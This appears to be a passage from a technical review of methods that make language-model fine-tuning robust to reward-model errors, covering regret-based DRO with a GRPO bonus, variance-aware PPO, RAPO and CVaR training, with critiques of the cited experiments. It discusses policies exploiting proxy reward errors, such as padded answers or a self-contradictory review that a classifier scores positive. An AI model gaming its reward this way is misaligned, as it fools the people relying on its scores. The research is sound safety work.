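$$\max_\pi\,\min_\Delta\,\sum_i \pi_i(\hat r_i+\Delta_i)\;=\;\max_\pi\Big\{\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\,\max_i\pi_i\Big\}.$$

The adversary takes $\delta$ points from the response that the policy gives most often. The regret rule solves

$$\min_\pi\,\max_\Delta\,\Big\{\max_i(\hat r_i+\Delta_i)-\sum_j\pi_j(\hat r_j+\Delta_j)\Big\}.$$

Here the adversary picks a rival response $i$ and adds $\delta$ to its reward. The rival gains $\delta$, but the policy gains $\delta\pi_i$ because it sometimes gives that response too, so regret grows by $\delta(1-\pi_i)$. Lowering the reward of some other response $j$ would add only $\delta\pi_j$, which is never more. The regret rule therefore becomes

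$$\min_\pi\Big\{\delta+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j\Big\}.$$

Wang and colleagues call $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ the uncovered reward. It is high when a response scores well but the policy rarely gives it.

### Water-filling with three responses

Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and $\delta=0.5$. The regret rule finds the best probabilities by a procedure called water-filling:

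1. Find the level $t$ at which the parts of the rewards above it add up to $\delta$. Here $(1.0-t)+(0.8-t)=0.5$, so $t=0.65$. The third response lies below this level.
2. Check that hedging is worth its cost. Lowering the level by a small amount $\epsilon$ reduces the largest uncovered reward by $\epsilon$, but moves a probability of $\epsilon/\delta$ from the top response to each lower-scoring response above the level. This pays only while those responses' shortfalls from the top score add up to less than $\delta$. The shortfall here is 0.2, so the level stays at 0.65. If the shortfalls were too large, the level would have to rise.
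3. Give each response below the top one a probability of $(\hat r_i-t)/\delta$, or zero if it lies below the level. The second response gets $0.15/0.5=0.3$.
4. Give the remaining 0.7 to the top response.

At $\delta=2$, all three responses lie above the level. The equation $2.0-3t=2$ gives $t=0$, the shortfalls total 1.0, and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

The worst-value rule always has a solution that splits probability evenly among the $k$ top-scoring responses, where $k$ maximises their average score minus $\delta/k$. At $\delta=0.5$, this difference is 0.50, 0.65 and 0.50 for one, two and three responses, so the rule uses two. At $\delta=2$, it is −1.0, −0.1 and 0, so the rule uses all three.

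| $\delta$ | Policy | Probabilities | Average proxy reward | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always the top response | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | Regret rule | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | Worst-value rule | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 2 | Always the top response | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.80 |
| 2 | Regret rule | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.84 | −0.16 | 1.16 |
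| 2 | Worst-value rule | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.67 |

At $\delta=2$, the worst-value rule gives the response scoring 0.2 as often as the one scoring 1.0, which is the kind of overcaution that Wang and colleagues object to. At $\delta=0.5$, the rule's worst-case regret is higher than that of always giving the top response.

In this example, both rules start using the second response when $\delta$ passes 0.2 and the third when $\delta$ passes 1.4, but the regret rule introduces each one gradually. At $\delta=0.21$, the regret rule gives the second response about 2% of the time, while the worst-value rule gives it half the time.

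### When regret is the better target

Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks every response correctly, the regret rule earns at least as much true reward as the worst-value rule. But with a correct ranking, always giving the top response would be even better. Hedging is useful only when the ranking may be wrong, and in that case the worst-value rule can earn more than the regret rule. If the true rewards of the first two responses in the example are 0.8 and 1.0, the reward model's error totals 0.4 points, which is within the adversary's budget of 0.5. The worst-value policy then earns 0.90, the regret policy 0.86 and the top-scoring response 0.80.

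The regret rule is also less cautious only for some uncertainty sets. Suppose the adversary may change every reward by up to 0.25, with no limit on the total change. It then lowers every reward by 0.25, which reduces the value of all policies equally, so the worst-value rule does not hedge and always gives the top response. The regret rule still gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, because Wang and colleagues show that this set affects it in the same way as a limit of 0.5 on the total change. They prefer to limit the total for practical reasons, and their proof that regret does better applies only to that kind of limit.

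Their other theoretical argument lets the adversary make larger errors on responses that the training data rarely cover. The worst-value rule then penalises a policy for relying on such responses. The regret rule depends only on the difference between the policy and its rivals, so a risk that they all share cancels out. This avoids a pointless penalty if every good policy must occasionally give an unusual response.

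But the regret rule can also push a policy towards unfamiliar responses. For example, suppose a familiar response makes up 99% of the data and scores 1.0, while a rare one makes up 1% and scores 0.8. If each error is weighted by the response's share of the data and the total is limited to 0.01, the rare response's reward may be off by a full point, so its true value could be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.8. A policy following the worst-value rule never gives the rare response because it might be terrible, while one following the regret rule gives it 40% of the time because it might be excellent. Overoptimisation often involves rare responses with uncertain rewards like this one. Wang and colleagues' guarantees apply to policies within a fixed distance of the starting policy, which limits the danger but does not remove it.

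*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that regret measures distance from the best case, so it does not separate beneficial performance from harmful performance. A regret of 0.2 could mean earning 0.8 when the best possible was 1.0, or −5.2 when the best possible was −5.0. A developer who wants to rule out serious harm also needs an absolute limit.

### Adding a bonus to GRPO

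A language model has too many possible responses for water-filling, so Wang and colleagues convert the rule into a reward for GRPO. Making response $i$ slightly more likely increases the average reward in proportion to $\hat r_i$. If that response has the largest uncovered reward, making it more likely also lowers the maximum in the regret formula in proportion to $\delta$. The exact rule therefore adds a bonus of $\delta$ to the reward for that response and leaves the other rewards unchanged.

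GRPO samples only a small group of responses and will probably miss the one that should get the bonus. Wang and colleagues therefore spread the bonus over all responses with a smooth version of the maximum:

$$\text{bonus}_i=\delta\,\frac{e^{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\hat r_j-\delta\pi_j)/\tau}}.$$

A lower temperature $\tau$ brings this closer to the exact rule but makes it harder to estimate from a few samples. The approximation error in the objective is at most $\tau\log n$. This bound is not very informative when $n$ is the number of possible texts, because $\log n$ is about 1,500 for texts of 128 tokens with a vocabulary of 150,000.

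The sum in the denominator also has to come from samples. A response that the policy gives often will turn up often in the sample, so the method divides its contribution by its probability. Whole responses have tiny probabilities, so the method rescales them to add up to one within the group of $G$ responses. With $\tilde\pi_k$ for the rescaled probability and $\tilde\delta$ for a budget on the matching scale, the reward becomes

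$$\tilde r_k=\hat r_k+\tilde\delta\,G\,w_k\tilde\pi_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{u_k}{\sum_\ell u_\ell},\qquad u_k=\frac{1}{\tilde\pi_k}\,e^{(\hat r_k-\tilde\delta\tilde\pi_k)/\tau}.$$

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean from these rewards and divides by their standard deviation, as usual. The bonus needs no extra model and very little extra computation. Here is a group of four responses with $\tilde\delta=10$ and $\tau=2$:

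| Response | Proxy reward | Rescaled probability | Bonus | Ordinary advantage | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 3.22 | 0.90 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.72 | −0.30 | −0.52 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.72 | −1.51 | −1.12 |

Responses 1 and 2 have the same score, but training now encourages the rarer one strongly and the common one hardly at all.

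The rescaling assumes that the sampled responses are about equally likely. If one is a million times less likely than another, its $u_k$ dominates the sum and every bonus falls to almost zero. Over 100 tokens, a 15% difference in average probability per token produces that ratio. The bonuses in real training may therefore have been much smaller than the budget suggests.

The budget itself can grow during training:

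$$\tilde\delta=\tilde\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The adversary's budget grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, so a policy that has moved further faces a more powerful adversary. The justification is an inequality that bounds the reward model's average error on the policy's responses. This bound rises with the KL divergence and also contains a term that stays fixed during training. The method uses KL divergence only to set the budget, not as a penalty. The experiments left out the starting budget $\tilde\delta_0$ and averaged the KL estimate over the last 20 updates.

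### Results against GRPO and standard DRO

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with 500 million parameters, on prompts from Anthropic's HH dataset. The proxy was a reward model of about 184 million parameters based on DeBERTa-v3, a text-understanding network. A larger DeBERTa-v3 reward model served as the gold judge. The researchers trained the proxy further on 20,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold judge, after which the proxy and the judge agreed on 85.7% of held-out pairs.

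Each run lasted 300 updates, with 16 prompts per update and 16 responses per prompt. The researchers ran each method with five random seeds and tested it on 512 held-out prompts every five updates. No method used a KL penalty. The table shows each method's average improvements over the starting policy at the point where its gold reward peaked.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL divergence |
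|---|---|---|---|
| Regret rule, smooth bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret rule, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| UWO, five reward models | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Mean of five reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

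InfoRM subtracts a penalty based on the internal representation of a second reward model. At nearly the same proxy reward and KL divergence, the full regret method had a much higher gold reward than standard DRO. This is evidence that the regret method chose better responses among those with high proxy reward, and did not just stay closer to the reference policy.

The comparison with standard DRO was uneven. The researchers used the gold judge to tune the regret method over roughly 35 combinations of budget and temperature, but for DRO they report a fixed budget and no search. With a budget of zero, DRO is the same as GRPO, which scored 1.27, so a search that included very small budgets should have found a setting that scored far above DRO's reported 0.79. The fixed budget was therefore too large for DRO, and the result doesn't measure how well DRO works when a developer tunes it.

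The simpler regret method, which gives its whole bonus to one response, did worse than both GRPO and PPO. With 16 responses and a bonus of 40 points, GRPO's normalisation gives the selected response an advantage of about 3.9 and all the others about −0.26, almost regardless of their scores. Replacing worst-case reward with worst-case regret was not enough to beat ordinary training. The gain appeared only with the smooth bonus and the growing budget, neither of which DRO used.

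The ensembles were also at a disadvantage because all five of their members were small networks, such as DistilBERT. Coste and colleagues had found that ensembles clearly helped when each member was as large as the single reward model the ensemble replaced.

The researchers plotted gold reward against KL divergence for each method, including after the peak. They acknowledge that every method can get worse once the policy has moved too far. But they give exact figures only for the peaks, so the numerical evidence is clearer for a higher peak than for a smaller decline afterwards. Those figures don't include standard deviations.

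Two further tests used proxies of different quality. With a larger reward model that agreed with the gold judge on 95.2% of pairs, the methods performed much more alike. With the original small proxy, which agreed on 73.6%, overoptimisation was worse and the methods differed more. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method helps most when the proxy is informative but still makes mistakes.

### Why robustness can make answers more varied

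When the adversary has a limited total budget, both rules spread probability over more responses as $\delta$ grows. The exponential of a policy's entropy gives the number of equally likely responses that would be just as varied. In the three-response example, this number is 1 with no hedging. At $\delta=0.5$ and $\delta=2$, it rises to 1.8 and 2.6 under the regret rule, and to 2 and 3 under the worst-value rule. If no two proxy rewards are equal, the regret policy is never more varied than the worst-value policy at the same $\delta$.

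A developer who wants a model to give the same answer every time may therefore find that guarding against reward errors makes its answers more varied. The growing budget strengthens this effect as the policy moves away from its starting point. In ordinary training the policy tends to concentrate on a few high-scoring responses, so the bonus might only slow that narrowing. Wang and colleagues did not measure how varied the responses were. They also did not compare their method with a simple entropy bonus, so some of its advantage may come from variety alone.

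Hedging protects the average over many responses better than it protects any single response. Suppose $\delta=2$ and the top response in the example is really worth −1.0 instead of 1.0. An unhedged policy that always gives it averages −1.0. The regret policy averages −0.16, but half of its responses are still worth −1.0. If the reward model is right, 10% of the regret policy's responses are worth only 0.2, while the unhedged policy's are all worth 1.0.

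At the extreme, the exact rules would make every possible text equally likely, and nearly all of those texts are gibberish. The trained method avoids this in practice because it can reward only responses that the current policy produces.

The formulas also treat every distinct text as a separate response with its own error. But a reward model that overrates padded answers will overrate their paraphrases too. If a policy splits its probability evenly among ten paraphrases of one padded answer, the worst-value penalty falls to a tenth, but the answers are just as bad. Variety protects against reward errors only if the responses differ in the features the reward model scores wrongly.

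## Measured spread between training runs and between answers

A developer who runs the same training recipe twice can get two policies of different quality, because each run samples different responses and may use a different reward model. Most of the experiments described so far cannot show how large this difference is, because they report a single run or an average over a few. Banerjee and colleagues, whose ten output layers scored the same answers differently, measured it by training 80 policies with each of two methods. Other researchers have tried to reduce the variation in quality among a single policy's answers, which requires a different kind of training.

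### Charging more for uncertain responses

The method that Banerjee and colleagues tested, variance-aware PPO, leaves the reward unchanged and alters the KL penalty. For each sampled response it trains on

$$\hat r(x,y)-\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward estimate. Ordinary PPO uses the same expression without $\sigma^2$. Making a response twice as likely as it was under the reference policy costs $0.69\beta$ if its variance is 1 and $6.2\beta$ if its variance is 9. UWO, by contrast, lowers an uncertain response's reward even if the policy gives it no more often than before.

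If every response had the same variance, the method would be ordinary PPO with a different $\beta$. It can improve on PPO only if variance differs between responses and those differences reflect real doubt about which response is better. A companion paper, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024), suggests that they may not. On reasoning tasks, the ten layers' scores for a preferred response had an average variance of 4.71, but the gap between the preferred and rejected scores had a variance of only 0.09. Nearly all of the disagreement between layers moved both scores together, which cannot change a preference. On chat, the gap's variance was larger, at 2.37.

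Banerjee and colleagues also give a formula for the ideal policy, in which each response's reference probability is multiplied by $\exp(\hat r/\beta\sigma^2)$. This cannot be right as it stands, because it depends on the arbitrary zero of the reward. Suppose two responses both score 0, with variances of 1 and 4, and $\beta=1$. The formula treats them equally. Adding 10 points to both scores should change nothing, but the formula now gives the first response $e^{7.5}$, or about 1,800 times, the weight of the second. Solving the problem with a Lagrange multiplier for the total probability gives

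$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-c}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}-1\Big),$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one and absorbs any constant in the rewards. Training uses the objective rather than the formula, so the slip does not affect the experiments.

### The chance of doing worse than the reference policy

Banerjee and colleagues define risk as the probability that training leaves the policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy had. They assume that each reward estimate equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of zero. They compare two policies that maximise the estimated reward within a limit on how far they move from the reference policy. The first policy's limit applies to the sum of squared changes in response probabilities, while the second's multiplies each squared change by the variance of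 that response's reward estimate before summing. Their main theorem states that the second policy's risk is never higher than the first's.

They illustrate it with three responses, of which the worst has the least certain estimate. In 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, the plain policy did worse than a uniform reference policy 39% of the time, and the variance-aware policy did so 0.15% of the time. (Since 0.15% of 1,000 is one and a half, the second figure cannot be a simple count.)

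A similar case shows why the weighting helps. Let the true rewards be 1, 2 and 3, and let the estimates have standard deviations of 5, 0.5 and 0.5. The plain update raises or lowers each probability in proportion to the estimate minus the average estimate. The policy's true gain is then proportional to

$$\hat r_3-\hat r_1,$$

so the policy gets worse whenever the noisy first estimate comes out above the third, which happens 34% of the time. The variance-aware update divides each response's change by its variance. The gain is then proportional to

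$$2.03\,\hat r_3-1.97\,\hat r_2-0.06\,\hat r_1,$$

which hardly depends on the noisy estimate, and the risk falls to 7%.

In both cases, the size of the step does not affect the risk. Moving half as far halves the gain or loss but leaves its sign the same. The variance between runs behaves differently. When $\beta$ is large, the ordinary KL-penalised policy gains approximately

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\approx\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(\hat r,\,r^{*}\big),$$

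so doubling $\beta$ halves the average gain and cuts the variance between runs to a quarter. Any method that makes the policy move less will therefore make runs agree more closely, even if it knows nothing about which rewards are uncertain. To credit the variance estimates, a test has to compare policies that have moved equally far from the reference policy.

### Eighty policies per method

Banerjee and colleagues tested seven pairings of a policy with a source of reward. For GPT-2, the reward was the average of the ten output layers, and a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold judge. For Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B, they asked one of three general language models to rate the aesthetic value of each text from 1 to 100 on behalf of a diverse population. The rating was an interval from $a$ to $b$, wider if people were likely to disagree. The training reward was a random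 number from that interval, with variance $(b-a)^2/12$.

| Policy and source of reward | Variance between runs, plain → variance-aware | Mean reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ensemble | 0.076 → 0.012 | 0.31 → 0.34 | 29% → 5% |
| Mistral, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 → 0.04 | 29.21 → 29.25 | 48% → 41% |
| Mistral, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.18 → 0.02 | 33.09 → 33.06 | 36% → 7% |
| Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.06 → 0.02 | 45.97 → 45.98 | 18% → 6% |
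| Qwen, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.05 → 0.02 | 28.37 → 28.36 | 29% → 24% |
| Qwen, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 → 0.02 | 32.12 → 32.13 | 39% → 16% |
| Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 → 0.02 | 46.01 → 46.00 | 29% → 24% |

Variance fell by a factor of 2.5 to 9, and no difference in the means was statistically significant. The risk fell significantly in four of the seven pairings, although Banerjee and colleagues report a significant fall in all seven. For the three smallest reductions, the test they name gives p-values of about 0.19, 0.24 and 0.24 with 80 policies per method, not the 0.03 to 0.04 they report.

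The means alone don't show how little training achieved. If the 80 averages follow a normal distribution, the table implies that the means in the six pairings with prompted judges were only about 0.02 to 0.22 points above the reference policy's on a 100-point scale. The listed learning rate for Qwen, $3.14\times10^{-9}$, is about 4,500 times lower than the one for GPT-2, so unless it is a misprint, the Qwen policies hardly changed.

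With gains this small, "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the method does not reduce performance. For Mistral with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the difference between the two means is uncertain by about ±0.09 points, several times the improvement from ordinary PPO. The GPT-2 result is stronger evidence, because ordinary PPO improved the reward by roughly 0.15 and the data rule out a loss of more than about a quarter of that.

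### Were the policies equally far from the reference?

For GPT-2, Banerjee and colleagues chose KL coefficients of 0.2 for ordinary PPO and 0.05 for the variance-aware version so that both would reach similar KL divergences. The choice is plausible, because the ten layers' scores had an average variance of between 4 and 6 on public test sets, which roughly offsets the fourfold difference in coefficients. In the other six pairings, an automatic controller adjusted the coefficient towards a KL divergence of 0.7 for both methods. But a response with a score interval 30 points wide has a variance of 75, so its variance-aware penalty starts out 75 times as strong, and the controller may not have corrected this in time. The paper does not report the KL divergence that any policy reached.

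Banerjee and colleagues also narrowed the rating scale in stages from 1–100 to 1–10, and the ratio of the two methods' variances fell from 4.5 to 1.8. They attribute this to the responses' uncertainties becoming more alike. But narrowing the scale also lowers the average uncertainty, and with it the extra KL penalty, so a method that worked only by limiting how far the policy moves would show the same pattern.

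Part of the measured variance also comes from the evaluation. Each policy's score is an average over one sampled answer per prompt, so with $M$ prompts

$$V_{\text{measured}}=V_{\text{runs}}+\frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{M}.$$

If answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 3 points and there are 350 prompts, the second term is 0.026. Variance-aware PPO had a measured variance of 0.02 in five of the six prompted pairings, across two policies and three judges. Sampling noise could account for most of that variance.

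Another weakness of the prompted pairings is that their "true" reward is the midpoint of the interval that the same prompted model gives, so the training reward is correct on average by construction. If Gemini overrates ornate prose, the midpoint overrates it too, and the experiment cannot detect a policy that exploits the error. Only the GPT-2 pairing used a separate judge. However, all 80 of its runs per method used the same ensemble average and so had the same reward errors, whereas the theorem describes what happens when those errors are redrawn.

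### A test with a limit on KL divergence

The companion paper addresses several of these problems. Its theorem adds the requirement that probabilities sum to one, which the first proof left out, and allows errors to be correlated between responses. Banerjee and colleagues prove that weighting the squared changes by the covariance of the reward errors gives the lowest risk of any such quadratic limit, as long as the steps are small enough that no probability reaches zero.

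A variance-weighted KL penalty, as used in variance-aware PPO, has that property only if the reference policy produces all responses equally often. In simulations with 100 responses and known true rewards, it reduced the risk from 19% to 6% under a uniform reference policy. When the reference policy produced its most common response 61% of the time, the risk was 37%, compared with 41% for the ordinary KL penalty. A KL penalty lets the policy change the probabilities of common responses the most, so a few noisy reward estimates can determine the outcome. Language models produce some responses far more often than others, so variance-aware PPO may lose much of its benefit when applied to them.

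Banerjee and colleagues therefore propose risk-aware policy optimisation (RAPO), which keeps PPO's usual KL penalty and changes the reward to

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\hat r(x,y)-c_x}{\sigma^2(x,y)},$$

where $c_x$ is the average reward for the prompt, with each response weighted by $1/\sigma^2$. Suppose three responses score 6, 5 and 3, with variances of 9, 1 and 1. Then $c_x$ is 4.1, and the new rewards are 0.21, 0.89 and −1.11. The second response now gets the most encouragement, although the first had the highest score. This combination doesn't reach the theoretical minimum either. In an exact calculation with 16 real answers to each of 512 prompts, the risk was 29% to 32% with ordinary rewards and a KL penalty, 23% to 27% with RAPO and 23% at the optimum.

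The full test used policies trained with PPO on AlpacaFarm instructions. Each run used one of the twenty output layers on a 1-billion-parameter network for its reward and the other nineteen to estimate variance. The reward errors therefore differed between runs, while the PPO seed stayed the same. A separate reward model, not used in training, scored the trained policies. The table gives the percentage of policies that did no better than the reference policy.

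| KL limit | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, ordinary PPO | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.2 | 26.7 | 37.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B, RAPO | 14.8 | 16.3 | 18.7 | 21.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary PPO | 27.7 | 36.3 | 47.2 | 55.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAPO | 7.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.7 |

UWO with $\lambda=0.1$ stayed within 2.5 points of ordinary PPO throughout. RAPO made little difference for Pythia until the policy had moved some way from the reference, but it made a large difference for Qwen even at the tightest limit.

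For each limit, the researchers took the last checkpoint whose KL divergence was no greater than that limit, so the two methods may be compared at different divergences. A RAPO run that never went beyond a divergence of 1 would supply the same policy at limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8, while an ordinary run might have moved further and got worse. Qwen's nearly constant figures under RAPO are consistent with such runs. The comparison at 0.5 is the most convincing, because neither method had room to move much further than the other.

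Other details make the size of the effect uncertain. The output layers picked the preferred response in only 58.6% of held-out pairs, so the test used very weak reward models. The sample count for Qwen is about 20 in the text but 60 to 69 in a table, and the reported percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of samples under either count. When the researchers reduced the ensemble from twenty layers to five, RAPO still had the lowest risk, but ordinary PPO's risk at the tightest limit rose from 28% to 48%. Ordinary PPO does not use the variance estimate, so something else must have changed.

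The paper also doesn't report the average gold reward. A method that nearly always gains a hundredth of a point would have a lower risk than one that gains a full point in 70% of runs and loses a little in the rest, though most developers would prefer the second.

### Bad answers from a single policy

Agreement between runs does not protect a user from the occasional bad answer. Suppose one policy gives ten answers to a prompt, with true rewards of

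$$-6,\;-1,\;1,\;2,\;2,\;3,\;3,\;4,\;4,\;5.$$

The average is 1.7. The CVaR at 20% is the average of the two worst answers, −3.5. At 10% it is −6, and at 100% it equals the ordinary average. An equivalent definition is easier to optimise:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-Z,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a threshold, and only answers that score below it count against the policy. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\eta=0$, the first two answers fall short by 6 and 1. The average shortfall over all ten answers is 0.7, and the result is again −3.5.

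Worst-case optimisation over reward models and CVaR training over answers address different faults. If the answer worth −6 contains a dangerous drug dose and the reward model correctly scores it −6, taking the minimum over an ensemble doesn't help. The policy would still maximise an average in which nine acceptable answers outweigh one terrible one, whereas CVaR training would concentrate on the terrible one. But if the reward model wrongly scores the dangerous answer 5, the two lowest scores are −1 and 1, and CVaR training concentrates on those answers instead. An ensemble could help here, provided one of its members gave the dangerous answer a low score.

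CVaR training will also teach the policy to avoid some good answers. Choosing the lowest scores favours responses that the reward model underrates, just as best-of-n favours responses that it overrates.

### Training on the worst part of each batch

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) adapted CVaR training to PPO in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. In each iteration the policy answers a batch of prompts, and training eventually uses only the answers with the lowest rewards. Using only those answers from the start would give the policy almost no successful answers to learn from, so they begin with a model already fine-tuned on positive text, train on whole batches at first and then gradually reduce the share of answers used. With 100 iterations and batches of 100 answers, for example, training might use every answer until iteration 30, about the worst 70 by iteration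 62 and the worst 40 from iteration 95 onwards.

This selection can pick an answer because its prompt is hard or because the answer is unusually poor for its prompt. Suppose an easy prompt gets answers worth 8 and 9, and a hard prompt gets answers worth 1 and 3. The worst half of the batch is then both answers to the hard prompt. The method therefore concentrates on hard prompts and may ignore an unusually poor answer to an easy one.

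Chaudhary and colleagues tested it on three tasks. In one, the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. In the other two, it had to continue text from Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts, two collections of online comments and prompts, without being toxic. They report average classifier scores for continuations of the most negative or toxic prompts, with the standard deviation over three training seeds in brackets. Higher scores are better.

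| Task and policy | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 (0.37) | −0.44 (0.51) |
| Jigsaw, GPT-2 | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.06 (0.06) |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 (0.08) | 2.83 (0.05) |
| Film reviews, GPT-J (one seed) | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The improvement on the two toxicity tasks is many times larger than chance would explain. On film reviews with GPT-2, it is about twice its standard error, which is not conclusive with three seeds. All these figures are averages over answers to the worst prompts, so they do not show what the worst 5% of answers to any one prompt were like. A developer worried about rare harmful output needs that information.

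Variation between training runs rose on two of the three GPT-2 tasks and fell on the third. Three seeds are too few to measure it well, but there is reason to expect an increase, because averaging over 40 answers from a batch instead of 100 makes the average about 1.6 times as noisy. A method that improves the worst answers can therefore make the result of a single training run less predictable.

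Chaudhary and colleagues say that their policy also did better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts. Their main evidence is a plot of average reward across prompts of different difficulty. With the same KL penalty, a policy trained to convergence to maximise average reward should score at least as high on average as one trained for a different objective. So if the claim is right, either ordinary training had probably not converged or the risk-averse policy had moved further from the reference. Their method adjusts the KL coefficient using only the low-reward answers, so the two policies may well have ended at different distances from the reference. The variance-aware experiments have the same problem, but here the extra movement may have favoured the new method.

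Perplexity rose slightly, from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 on film reviews and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. Training on a smaller share of answers raised it further. For GPT-2, cutting the final share from 40% to 20% raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. But Chaudhary and colleagues calculate perplexity on a fixed set of real positive reviews, so it measures how well the model predicts other people's writing, not how fluent its own writing has become.

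In one of their samples, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse policy continues "was fantastic and I loved", and the classifier gives it a positive score. The review contradicts itself, but neither the classifier's score nor the perplexity figure can show this.

The diversity measures barely changed. On film reviews, the share of distinct words fell from 0.887 to 0.874, and the share of distinct word pairs stayed at 0.966. These figures mainly measure repetition within a text. A policy that gave every user the same paragraph would also score highly if the paragraph's wording were varied, so the figures are a poor measure of the variety between answers that regret-based training tends to increase.

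### Choosing the level of caution at the time of use

The right value of $\alpha$ depends on the application. Someone asking for medical advice needs protection from the worst 1% of answers, but the same setting might make a story dull. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one policy that takes both the prompt and $\alpha$ as input, so a developer can choose the level of caution without retraining.

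Their objective applies CVaR to each prompt separately, which avoids the mixing of hard prompts with bad answers. A second network predicts the threshold $\eta$ for each prompt and risk level. An answer with reward $G$, from which the KL charge has already been subtracted, then contributes

$$\eta-\frac1\alpha\max(\eta-G,\,0)$$

to the objective. If the ten example rewards are values of $G$, with $\alpha=0.2$ and $\eta=0$, the two worst answers contribute −30 and −5, and the other eight contribute 0. The average is −3.5, as before. The eight better answers all count the same, so nothing rewards the policy for turning an adequate answer into an excellent one. The factor $1/\alpha$ also multiplies any error in a low score by five.

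Liu and colleagues make the policy respond to the risk level $\alpha$ by storing several sets of adjustments to the language model's weights and using a small network to set their mix at each level. They found this more reliable than stating the risk level in the prompt. They report that, in experiments with Pythia-70M, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the single policy performed about as well as separate policies trained for each level. They also prove that if the training levels are close together, the policy performs nearly as well at levels between them.

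Per-prompt training needs many answers to each prompt. A group of 16 answers has a 44% chance of containing no answer from the worst 5%, so at low values of $\alpha$ many updates would contain no example of the behaviour the method is meant to prevent. Batch-wide selection, as used by Chaudhary and colleagues, always provides something to train on but concentrates training on hard prompts. Both methods take the reward model's scores as given, so a more cautious setting cannot reveal a harmful answer that the reward model scores highly.

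### What a fair test of stability requires

The number of training runs limits the claims about variance that a study can support. The table shows the smallest ratio between two methods' variances that is significant at the 5% level in a standard F-test, which assumes normally distributed results.

| Runs per method | Variance ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 39 |
| 5 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 2.5 |
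| 80 | 1.6 |

Banerjee and colleagues found seven reductions, ranging from 2.5-fold to 9-fold, none of which would have been significant with five runs per method. What should vary between runs also depends on the claim being tested. If a developer plans to retrain the reward model each time, every run needs its own reward model, trained from a new seed. If the reward model is fixed, only the policy's training seed should change. In either case, each policy needs to answer each evaluation prompt several times so that differences between policies can be separated from sampling noise.

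Each method also needs a comparison at equal KL divergence, using the values the policies reached rather than the controller's targets. The simplest control is ordinary PPO with a stronger KL penalty, tuned until its policies end up as far from the reference as those of the new method. A more precise control for variance-based methods is to shuffle the variance estimates among the responses in each batch. The average KL penalty then starts out the same, but the estimates no longer indicate which responses are uncertain. If runs agree just as closely after shuffling, the ensemble's only contribution is a stronger penalty.

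The judge should be different from the reward model used in training and, ideally, trained on different preference data, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that a judge trained on the same data missed some overoptimisation. For claims about harmful answers, people should read part of the sample, including answers that the reward model scored highly. The sample must also be large, since getting 20 answers from the worst 5% requires about 400 answers to the same prompt. If a developer draws 300 answers and finds none harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1%.

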